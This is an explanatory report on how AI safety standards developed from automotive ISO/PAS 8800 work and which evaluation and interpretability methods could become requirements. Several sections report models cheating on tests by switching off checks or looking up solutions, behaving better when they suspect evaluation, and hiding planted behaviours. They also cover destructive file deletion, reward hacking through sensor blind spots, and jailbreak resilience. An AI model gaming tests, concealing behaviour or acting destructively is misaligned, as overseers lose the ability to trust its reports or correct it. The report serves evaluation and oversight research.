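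A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that the car brakes in time for pedestrians on town roads, by day and at dusk. This claim rests on narrower ones, which are that the detection distances are right for the car's brakes, that the training pictures resemble those roads, and that the detector meets its distances on pictures not used in training. Each needs evidence, such as a track report. The argument also includes explicit assumptions, for instance that the brakes work, which the ISO 26262 analysis has to support. Setting out the claims and assumptions this way lets an assessor challenge a particular step.

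Researchers had started to apply this idea to machine learning before UL 4600 appeared. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, used an assurance case, a broader name for the same kind of argument, to examine neural networks for perception. In 2019 Simon Burton and colleagues at Bosch, the car parts supplier, published a joint paper with researchers at the University of York. York's own method followed in February 2021 as Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out six stages:

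1. Decide what the learned component has to do for the whole system to be safe.
2. Turn that into requirements that developers can measure on a model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify the model on data that had no influence on its training.
6. Put the model into the system and test the two together.

Each stage produces part of an argument, and the parts combine into a safety case for the component. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, stage 1 might require a car 50 metres from a crossing to identify the pedestrians there in their correct positions. Stage 2 turns this into a requirement that the box the model draws around each pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit.

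Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, and believed they were the first outsiders to use the whole method. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence, and their safety case was large even though SMIRK operates in very few conditions. They also found that the formula for choosing between trained models sets the trade-off between missed pedestrians and false alarms, so the team has to agree on it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that AMLAS mostly covers development, and that filling in its templates by hand may not work for systems with many learned components.

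### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Engineers still use ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and conventional software errors, and they analyze hazards for the whole vehicle under the older standards. They apply ISO/PAS 8800 once they have given the AI system safety requirements. The specification's life cycle runs from refining those requirements through design, data, testing and safety analysis to monitoring on the road, and developers return to earlier steps when a later one exposes a problem.

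The clearest public account of how this works is Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, which BSI published. Richard Hawkins, the first author of AMLAS, applies the document to a detector for stop signs. He derives each requirement from the one above it:

| Level | Requirement in the stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | A permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
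| AI component | Detect signs in the right place in 95% of camera frames within 80 metres, and locate them to within 1.2 metres |
| Model | Score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, in every listed condition of weather, light, damage and obstruction |
| Data | Show signs used on UK roads, box the whole sign even if something hides part of it, and cover each viable combination of conditions |

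Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. Because the score covers several safety requirements, the developer has to justify why 0.90 is enough for each. Hawkins describes this step but doesn't work through it.

The component requirement also has a weakness, because a detector that detected 19 signs in every frame and never detected the 20th would meet the 95% threshold. Missing 5% of frames does no harm if the misses are scattered along the approach to each sign. At 50 km/h a car takes nearly six seconds to cover 80 metres, so a camera taking 30 frames a second records about 170. Hawkins expects the system's architect to set how many frames the car needs for each sign, and the wording of the component requirement should reflect that.

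ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define a life cycle for their datasets, analyse how gaps in the data could violate a safety requirement, and trace each data requirement to the safety requirement it supports. Hawkins's example shows how demanding this is. He lists six conditions with three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations. One picture of each of the 43 types of sign in every combination would take about 74,000 pictures, and his dataset has about 52,000. Some combinations can't occur, so the real shortfall is smaller. He still has to fill gaps with artificial fog, rain and glare, some of it made with generative AI, and check samples by eye. The pictures came from German roads, so he also has to remove signs that Britain doesn't use.

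People who took no part in development then build the test set and add difficult cases. In the example, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches a strength of 0.5. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to report a limit like this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who could then have the function switch off in thick fog.

All of this evidence goes into an assurance argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes the argument in ISO/PAS 8800 as an activity spanning the entire life cycle, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on re-evaluating the argument periodically while cars are in use. Burton had already argued in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, a blog post for York, that a perfect argument is never possible at design time, so developers have to keep monitoring performance in the field.

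Many of the requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 are to provide a "justification". Two assessors may disagree on whether a justification is good enough, which would be a problem under the European Commission's checklist. Another limit, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), is that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already broken the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into error rates for the AI component. This hasn't been done for cars that drive themselves under some conditions and hand back control on request.

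### Why a PAS, and what has followed

ISO doesn't say outright why it chose a PAS over a full standard, but the introduction contains a likely reason. AI has so many uses in cars, and the technology changes so quickly, that ISO considered it "not possible" to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk. A PAS suited that situation because it has a lower bar for approval and is reviewed early. The industry was also familiar with the process because SOTIF had started as a PAS.

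The first papers on machine learning and ISO 26262 appeared in 2017, and ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024, so it took about seven years to get from research to a published document. The interval is twelve years if counted from a 2012 paper by Spanfelner and colleagues, cited by Salay and colleagues, that raised the specification problem for driver assistance. ISO had a working group on the project by September 2021, when it presented the work to the UN group that prepares rules for automated vehicles. The committee stage therefore took at least 39 months, about half of the seven years.

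It is harder to say which papers shaped the text. ISO's original proposal for the project included addressing gaps in ISO 26262, and the finished document has an annex analysing those gaps for machine learning. Salay and colleagues had done the same analysis in 2017, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) continued it by adapting Part 6 requirement by requirement. The order of steps also resembles AMLAS, and Hawkins sits on the British mirror committee. But any team following normal safety engineering might have chosen a similar order, and some of the resemblance in the stop-sign example may come from the example's author.

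AI safety research also played a small part in this. Both 2017 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. Salay and colleagues used it to describe a car that is penalized for driving too close to others and learns to avoid the penalty by exploiting blind spots in its sensors.

ISO is already replacing ISO/PAS 8800. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts will add detail for particular methods. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered both as projects for full international standards. ISO usually takes 18 to 36 months, so they would appear between April 2028 and October 2029, more than ten years after the first papers.

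Work on metrics is further behind. The project described in DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* began in June 2026 and will produce only a technical report. The working group began a report on use cases on the same day. The older standards are also changing. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) is listed as under review, and ISO has put a third edition of ISO 26262 out for enquiry. According to UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, the new edition will adapt Part 6 to machine learning and is expected in 2027 at the earliest.

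### How far the analogy with AI safety holds

A carmaker can design a car so that a function switches on only on motorways in daylight. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, and they are why Hawkins could list six conditions and check his data against them. People can ask a general chatbot about any subject in any language, so its developer has no such list, and nobody can say whether the test data are complete. A company that uses the same model to sort benefit claims for one agency could write a rough list. The method therefore transfers better to products with a narrow purpose, which include many of the high-risk systems under the AI Act.

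The chain of requirements for the stop-sign detector starts from a tolerable number of missed signs. A carmaker has some basis for choosing that number, because police and insurers record crashes and human drivers provide a comparison. Hawkins and colleagues list existing systems, existing standards and the views of stakeholders as sources for such criteria. A developer trying to set a tolerable rate at which a model gives usable help with a weapon gets little from existing systems or standards, because no earlier product did the same thing and there are few recorded incidents. That leaves the views of stakeholders, who may disagree.

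ISO/PAS 8800 could also leave hazard analysis to standards that companies had used for years, and its committee had an established group of regulators to brief three years before publication. A committee writing about chatbots or AI agents would have to settle much of this itself.

The estimate from a million kilometres of test driving also relies on drivers and pedestrians not trying to fool the detector. People trying to jailbreak a model keep changing their prompts until one works, then share the result. A low failure rate one month is therefore weak evidence of a low rate the next. SOTIF doesn't help with this because it excludes deliberate attacks.

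Some of what the industry did would work without these advantages. The analysis by Salay and colleagues needed no accident data or regulator. They sorted the techniques in a standard that companies already used into those that still worked for a neural network, those that needed adapting and those that did not apply. A few safety researchers could do the same with EN 18286 or the draft on risk management, using a large language model as the test case. The committee would get a list of clauses to fix, which is easier to act on than a general warning that the standard doesn't suit AI.

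Tracing each data requirement back to a harm also works outside the car industry. Even when nobody can put a number on the acceptable risk, an assessor can still see which tests matter and why. Publishing a complete worked example is useful in other fields too. Borg and colleagues released their whole safety case along with the software, so other researchers could see how much evidence even a tiny system needs. Developers of frontier models have started to discuss safety cases, and public examples would help them for the same reason.

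Monitoring after release matters even more for language models than for cars, because suppliers update the models so often. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying an AI system. A committee working on other kinds of AI could borrow the clause's structure, which doesn't depend on crash statistics or a defined set of roads.

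## Which evaluation methods can become requirements?

A committee that wants a clause about chatbots has no equivalent of a list of road conditions to work from, so it has to start from the evaluations researchers already run. The clause could set the test procedure, what the tester reports, how the tester calculates uncertainty, or a pass mark. Committees could already write clauses on procedure or reporting for most kinds of evaluation, but pass marks are much harder to defend.

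| Kind of evaluation | What it measures | What a standard could require now | Could it set a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Score on a set of tasks that software grades | Procedure, records and statistics | For a narrow use, if someone maintains the tasks |
| Red-teaming | What skilled attackers can get a system to do | A record of effort, access and findings, and a response to each serious finding | Not until different teams get similar results |
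| Dangerous-capability test | Whether a model could help with something like a weapon | Procedure, including a serious attempt to get the model's best performance | Only as a trigger for more safeguards |
| Human-uplift trial | How much better people do a task with the model than without it | Trial design and statistics | A limit on uplift, if the trial is large enough |
| Propensity test | How often a model tends to do something, such as deceive | Reporting | No |

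### What ISO/IEC and NIST have drafted

SC 42's main work on this is the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. Part 7 covers red-teaming, and Part 8 covers systems that take text prompts and answer in text, which includes most chatbots. According to ISO, Part 8 will contain requirements and guidance on assessing quality, "which encompasses safety", and on analysing and documenting the results. The project began on 12 September 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, under a joint working group with the ISO/IEC subcommittee for software engineering. In June 2026 Part 8 was still a working draft. At ISO's usual pace it would appear between March 2027 and September 2028.

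Part 8 will be a technical specification, so following it won't give a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Its scope also leaves a gap, because a tester who reads only the text of an agent that runs code or books flights may miss what the agent did through its tools. ISO/IEC 23282, which ISO describes as an existing standard that Part 8 builds on, was still in development in July 2026 and could change.

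NIST publishes voluntary guidance on similar subjects in its AI 800 series:

- AI 800-1 covers the risk that people misuse powerful models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) gives March 2025 as the deadline for comments on the second draft, and NIST still listed it as a draft a year later.
- AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the first draft for comment from January to March 2026 and promised guidelines on other kinds of evaluation later.
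- AI 800-3 covers the statistics of benchmark scores, and NIST published it in February 2026.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is made up of government institutes from nine countries and the EU. In July 2026, its *Best Practice* (2026) built on the AI 800-2 draft. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first guidance of this kind. All of this guidance is voluntary, but it could reach ISO/IEC through NIST's zero draft on testing.

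### Automated benchmarks

Much of the Network's advice could become "shall" clauses, because an assessor could check the records. It advises evaluators to:

- use separate tasks for adjusting prompts and for the reported score
- record the model version, the company that ran it, the settings and the version of the test code
- keep full logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions
- run each task several times and report the uncertainty
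- check a sample against human judgement if a language model does the grading

As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for adjustment and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Suppose a tester reserves 125 tasks from a 500-task benchmark for the final score. If the model gets 90% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 5.3 points either way, compared with 2.6 if it got 90% right on all 500. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and cares more about the absolute number of tasks, so a standard should require testers to keep the two sets separate but let them choose the shares.

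Other parts of the advice are harder to turn into requirements. For example, evaluators should explain why a benchmark measures the ability they care about, but assessing that explanation takes as much judgement as assessing the justifications in ISO/PAS 8800.

A committee also has to decide what evaluators must report besides the average. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on more than 500 runs of 14 models and used twelve measures of reliability. A standard that required all twelve would be expensive to follow, and there is not yet an agreed shorter list.

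### What an accuracy score refers to

In AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes two things a single score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions someone could have asked. The two need different calculations of uncertainty, as NIST's *New Report* explains.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that NIST analysed, is about that size, with 198 questions by CodeSOTA's count. If a model always gets 160 of the 200 right and gets each of the other 40 right half the time, it averages 90%.

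Its results vary for two reasons. The model has different chances on different questions, and the variance of those chances (*B*) is 0.04. It also answers some questions inconsistently, which adds an average variance within each question (*W*) of 0.05. With *n* questions and *k* tries at each, the 95% margins are:

- benchmark accuracy: 1.96 × √(*W* / *nk*)
- generalized accuracy: 1.96 × √(*B* / *n* + *W* / *nk*)

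| Tries per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±4.2 points |
| 10 | ±1.0 | ±2.9 |
| 100 | ±0.3 | ±2.8 |

Repeating the questions can make the margin of error for the set itself as small as the tester likes. Repetition can't bring the margin for the wider range of questions below about 2.8 points, because it gives no information about questions outside the set. Reducing that margin further requires adding questions.

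Suppose a clause requires that "accuracy shall be above 88%, with 95% confidence". After ten tries per question, the model passes on benchmark accuracy, with an interval of 89% to 91%, but fails on generalized accuracy, with an interval of about 87% to 93%. The clause has to specify which accuracy applies, and a buyer will usually care about generalized accuracy, since customers won't ask the benchmark's questions.

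NIST also tried a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the chance of a right answer. The chance is 50% if the two are equal and 88% if the ability is 2 units higher. The method assumes that the difficulties follow a common pattern, so its estimate for each question can draw on results from all the others. On data from 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST found that it gave similar scores to simple averaging, often with narrower margins of error. These narrower margins are valid only if the assumption is roughly right, so a standard could allow the method but should require testers to disclose its use and check the fit.

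NIST's analysis also separates models that are consistently wrong on a few questions from models that are occasionally wrong on all of them. The tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but answered one task's questions much more consistently than the other's. Consistency matters for safety because two models that both refuse 99% of harmful requests overall can respond differently to repeated attempts. Suppose one model always refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests and always answers the last, while another refuses each request 99% of the time. If someone repeats a request 100 times, the first model never answers unless that request is the one it always answers, but the second has a 63% chance of answering at least once, whichever request it is.

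A standard could require every report to give the number of questions, the number of tries per question, which accuracy the interval describes, and how much the answers varied when questions were repeated.

### Red-teaming and AILuminate

In its ARIA programme, NIST tests models, red-teams them and observes people using them. Przybocki of NIST said in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that red-teaming and field testing can reveal effects "not known ahead of time". It is difficult to write a fixed procedure for finding such effects. When NIST reported on the pilot, it was also still developing statistical methods to carry measurement uncertainty through to its combined scores.

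A pass mark based on findings would also reward bad testing. If a standard required "no serious findings", a provider that hired an expert team for 400 hours and fixed eleven of the twelve serious faults it found would fail, while one that paid a student for an afternoon and found nothing would pass. A better standard would require a record of the team's hours, skills and access to the system, and a fix or written justification for every serious finding.

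Part of red-teaming can become a benchmark if testers agree on a set of prompts. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, does this for 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 test prompts and 109 tested models. AILuminate has safety tests in English, French and Chinese, and jailbreak tests in English. Developers can practise on a public set of prompts, while MLCommons keeps another set hidden. Specialised models assess the answers, and each system gets one of five grades.

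In version 1.0, a system earned the middle grade if it gave about as many unacceptable answers as a reference system built from existing models. This threshold changes as the models on the market change, so it goes out of date more slowly than a fixed number. But it bases what is acceptable on what companies already achieve, which may be too lenient for a children's tutor and needlessly strict for a tool that only sorts invoices.

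For jailbreaks, MLCommons reports a "resilience gap", the difference between a system's share of acceptable answers in ordinary use and under attack. A clause would need both rates, because a limit on the gap alone could favor a worse system. A system that falls from 99% to 84% has a gap of 15 points, while one that falls from 80% to 78% has a gap of only 2, although it is worse in both conditions.

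MLCommons can propose its method to ISO/IEC as a liaison of SC 42, but so far the method hasn't been adopted. MLCommons says its benchmarks support international standards organisations, and it presents the resilience gap as a source of auditable records for ISO/IEC 42001. A company could use AILuminate that way, but the standard doesn't require this benchmark or any other. ISO's public description of Part 8 doesn't mention AILuminate either.

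### Dangerous capabilities and human uplift

A provider wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test, and the easiest way to get one is to test badly, with a clumsy prompt or too little time to reason. A standard that set a maximum score would reward this unless it also required elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out the model's full capability. The Network asks evaluators to record what they tried, what they discarded and why, and an assessor could check those records.

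DualChem shows that a benchmark score can be a poor measure of danger. Scale AI released the benchmark in October 2026 with CAISI, which had recently renamed itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got about 50% right, and the best got about 67%. Models also answered most of the questions they had flagged as having possible harmful uses.

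Suppose a novice needs ten correct steps and the model gets each right 67% of the time. If he can't tell when a step has gone wrong, he succeeds about 2% of the time. If he notices each failure and can try each step up to three times, with an independent 67% chance each time, he succeeds about 69% of the time. The model's score is the same in both cases. A committee could sensibly use the score as a trigger for stronger safeguards or a trial with people, but it shouldn't treat a score below the trigger as proof of safety.

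A human-uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare their performance. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI published the first draft of NIST's guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and will take comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term a recent executive order told federal agencies to use in place of artificial intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

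Uplift trials are hard to turn into requirements mainly because they need many participants. If 10% of people succeed at a task with internet search and 20% succeed with the model, a trial needs about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 in each group, researchers would miss it at least four times out of five. A very small trial would therefore be the easiest way to meet a clause requiring "no statistically significant uplift".

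The clause should limit the upper end of the confidence interval instead. Suppose 3 of 30 people succeed in each group. The measured uplift is zero, but the trial can't rule out an uplift of about 15 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes roughly 280 people per group. Few companies could repeat a trial of that size for every new version of a model, so a standard would also have to specify which changes to a model require a new trial.

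### Tests of a model's tendencies

Propensity tests measure what a model is inclined to do, such as whether it will lie to finish a task. The Network left them out of its guidance, but its warning about "evaluation awareness" applies especially to them. A model may behave differently when the prompt suggests it is being evaluated. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, but it may have done so without writing it down. Measuring this unwritten recognition is an open research problem.

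Suppose a model lies in 12 of 1,000 test runs, a rate of 1.2%. In 400 of the runs it writes that this may be a test, and it never lies in those, so the rate in the other 600 is 2%. If it also recognised half of those 600 as tests without saying so, and behaved well in them, the rate in the remaining 300 would be 4%. A standard could require the tester to report the first two rates. Nobody can calculate the third without knowing how often the model silently recognises a test, so any pass mark would apply only to behaviour under observation.

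### Why fixed pass marks fail

If a standard sets a pass mark on a named benchmark, the benchmark has to remain a useful test for as long as the standard is in force. When the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That took 14 months, while ISO's fastest usual schedule for writing a standard is 18 months. Epoch AI also had to correct the benchmark during that time, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

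SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, would have been a flawed requirement even though human reviewers had checked it before OpenAI released it in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so with a pass mark of 90%, a model could have solved every problem correctly and still failed. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a model could have passed partly from memory.

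The scoring rule can matter even more than the tasks. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. The estimates ranged from 11 hours, if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, to more than 270 hours under a different scoring rule. METR did not consider the figures robust. If a standard had imposed extra duties on models with time horizons above 40 hours, a working week, the scoring rule alone would have decided whether the standard covered this model.

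NIST found models that cheated by looking up solutions online, crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness, or switching off the checks in a coding task. The cautious way to score these runs depends on the purpose of the test. A buyer who wants a competent assistant should count them as failures. In a test of dangerous capabilities, that would be lenient, because a model that can get round its restrictions has shown a skill that matters. A standard should require one score that counts these runs as failures and another that counts them as successes, and its procedure would have to include the rule for recognising cheating.

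### A fixed method with replaceable tasks

A standard can avoid some of these problems by fixing the method and letting someone else update the tasks. ISO does something like this for currency codes, where an outside agency maintains the list that the standard relies on. For AI, NIST launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026, which grades models on data that only NIST has (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It starts with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

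ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the four-stage method in NIST's draft AI 200-2, which each organisation uses to build its own assessment. The method would adapt to almost any product, but two companies would end up with different tests, and a buyer couldn't compare their scores.

Replaceable tasks do help with saturation and errors. FrontierMath's maintainers could retire old problems and correct faulty ones without reopening a standard. But a new set is seldom exactly as hard as the old one, so the pass mark has to change too. If a reference model scores 70% on the old tasks and 55% on the new ones, the new tasks are about 0.65 units harder on the ability scale that NIST's mixed models use, so an old pass mark of 80% becomes about 68%.

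That calculation fails if the reference model had seen the old tasks in training. If it would have scored 60% on them without that exposure, the new tasks are only about 0.2 units harder, and the pass mark should be about 77%, nine points higher than calculated. The maintainer therefore needs several reference models, including some trained before the old tasks became public. There also has to be a rule for products that passed on a task set later found to be faulty. SWE-bench Verified was in use for about a year and a half before OpenAI's audit, long enough for many products to pass.

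METR's two figures came from the same runs, so replacing the tasks would not have removed the difference between them. The committee would have had to specify the method, including how to treat cheating, before anyone tested the model.

Secret test questions are a harder problem because they conflict with the neutrality principle in ISO and IEC drafting, as secret jailbreak prompts would. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so DualChem's questions are not public. AILuminate's practice prompts partly address the conflict with neutrality by letting providers rehearse with the same grading method. A standard could also let several accredited laboratories hold the hidden tasks, though each additional laboratory would make a leak more likely.

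New tasks do not solve evaluation awareness either. A model that recognises the style of a test can do so in questions it has never seen, and if the standard fixes the prompt format, every new set will share the same cues. For propensity tests, the committee should therefore leave the format open and require testers to show how closely their prompts resemble real use.

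## Can interpretability and other immature alignment methods enter a standard?

A tester who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether it silently recognised the test. Interpretability researchers look for signs of this inside the model, but their methods are much newer than benchmarks. A committee can use a new method without turning it into a test, and SC 42 has already published a specification on part of the subject.

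### What TS 6254 contains

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (TS 6254, 2025) is a technical specification that describes ways of explaining machine-learning models and gives guidance on choosing among them. A 2020 technical report from SC 42 had already surveyed explainability methods. *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023) gave 2024 as the expected date for the specification, but it appeared in September 2025. ISO/IEC say organisations can use its methods to comply with regulation, but following the specification gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

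ISO/IEC define explainability as the property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Their specification covers who needs explanations, from developers to the people a decision affects, and what explanations can contribute at each stage of a system's life. Its longest clause describes explanation methods. Some estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, some remove part of the system to see what changes, and others build models simple enough for a person to read.

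None of the headings names the main techniques for studying a large model's internal mechanisms. Some of those techniques could fit under "global" methods, which explain a model's typical operation, but that part is only about four pages long. The definitions also fit this research loosely. Interpretability researchers want the rationale for a decision, which is the information the system based it on. A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft counts that as an explanation, but it also counts a justification, which is information sufficient to reach the decision whether or not the system used it.

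The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how closely the decisions an explanation predicts match those the system makes. Suppose a bank's model rejects loan applicants because of their postcode, but an explanation tool reports that it rejects them because of low income. If the two rules agree for 97 applicants out of 100, the explanation has high behavioural accuracy even though it gives the wrong reason.

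### What current methods can show

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one concept in the activations, such as whether the text mentions a politician. A *sparse autoencoder* learns, without labels, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept a person could name.

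Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether those features help with a practical job. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels and built several probes for each, some from sparse autoencoder features and some by simpler methods such as logistic regression. They then used a validation set to choose a probe for each dataset. With plenty of data, they chose the autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than when they chose from only the simple methods. They also found no average gain from the autoencoders when data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. They acknowledge that autoencoders may still help with other tasks.

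*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to safety. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and were trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised that to 58.0% without access to the model's internals, by generating many different text openings for the model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. Tools that use the internals did help on average with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confession, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%.

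Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method in which one copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words and another copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description. A description scores higher the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Anthropic tested the method on a model it had given a hidden motive. Auditors using the method found the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other interpretability tools.

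Anthropic already uses interpretability before it releases models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic writes that it "experimented with" several such methods while assessing the model's alignment. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on analysis of the model's internals. Anthropic's main results for Mythos 5, reported in June 2026, include an interpretability finding that the model sometimes takes destructive actions while aware that they are transgressive.

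The same work gives a first estimate of how often a model silently suspects a test. In a test of whether Claude destroys files while coding, descriptions of its activations showed signs of this suspicion in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in real conversations. Suppose a model deletes important files in 1% of test runs and always behaves well when it suspects a test. If the 16% estimate is right, the model deletes files in about 1.2% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test, so the correction is small. If the method misses half the cases of suspicion, the rate is about 1.5%.

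### Interpretability against the needs of a test

To set a pass mark for a test, a committee needs a defined quantity, a ground truth to check the measurement against, and results that agree across laboratories.

Interpretability has many metrics, but most don't measure what a safety clause would cover. The score in Anthropic's method measures how well a second copy of a model rebuilds some numbers from the first copy's description of them. In principle, a description could score well and still mislead a human reader. Anthropic found that the descriptions sometimes include details that aren't in the text the model was given. A person can catch those errors by reading the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises a related worry about Anthropic's evaluations in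 general. The evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Establishing ground truth is the hardest part. Nobody has an independent record of which concepts a model uses, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues tested their probes on practical tasks. Planted behaviours are the best substitute so far because the researchers know the right answer, but they may be easier or harder to find than a fault that arises by accident. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent always submits ten guesses, so its success rate doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model.

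At these detection rates, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 58% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance that the audited model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. If the auditor finds 15%, the chance falls only to about 8.6%.

Results differ between training runs even inside one laboratory. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. On Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, two runs shared 30% of their features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Across 96 autoencoders trained on the much smaller GPT-2, a feature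 from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. The stable features carried most of the useful information, while the unstable ones mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. The unstable features also fell within a region of the activations that recurred across runs.

Suppose a clause required a provider to list every feature related to deception, and one laboratory listed 20. A second laboratory would find about 6 of them at the Llama rate and 15 at the GPT-2 rate. Deception features may be more stable than average because they concern meaning rather than punctuation, but a committee would want that measured. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that pooling features from several runs makes them more stable, so a written procedure could require pooling.

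A probe for one labelled concept comes closest to a usable test, because it has a detection rate and two laboratories with the same labelled data can compare results. This works for a concept like "this text is about weapons". A probe for "the model is lying" first needs examples labelled as lies rather than mistakes, and there is no ground truth for those labels. A company that rents a model through an online interface usually can't run any of these methods, because it can't see the activations.

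### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent. Anyone with access to the text can read it, so it looks easier to standardise than activations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body for frontier developers, recommends standardised evaluations of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, with the results in model cards. According to the brief, interpretability cannot yet give the same level of insight.

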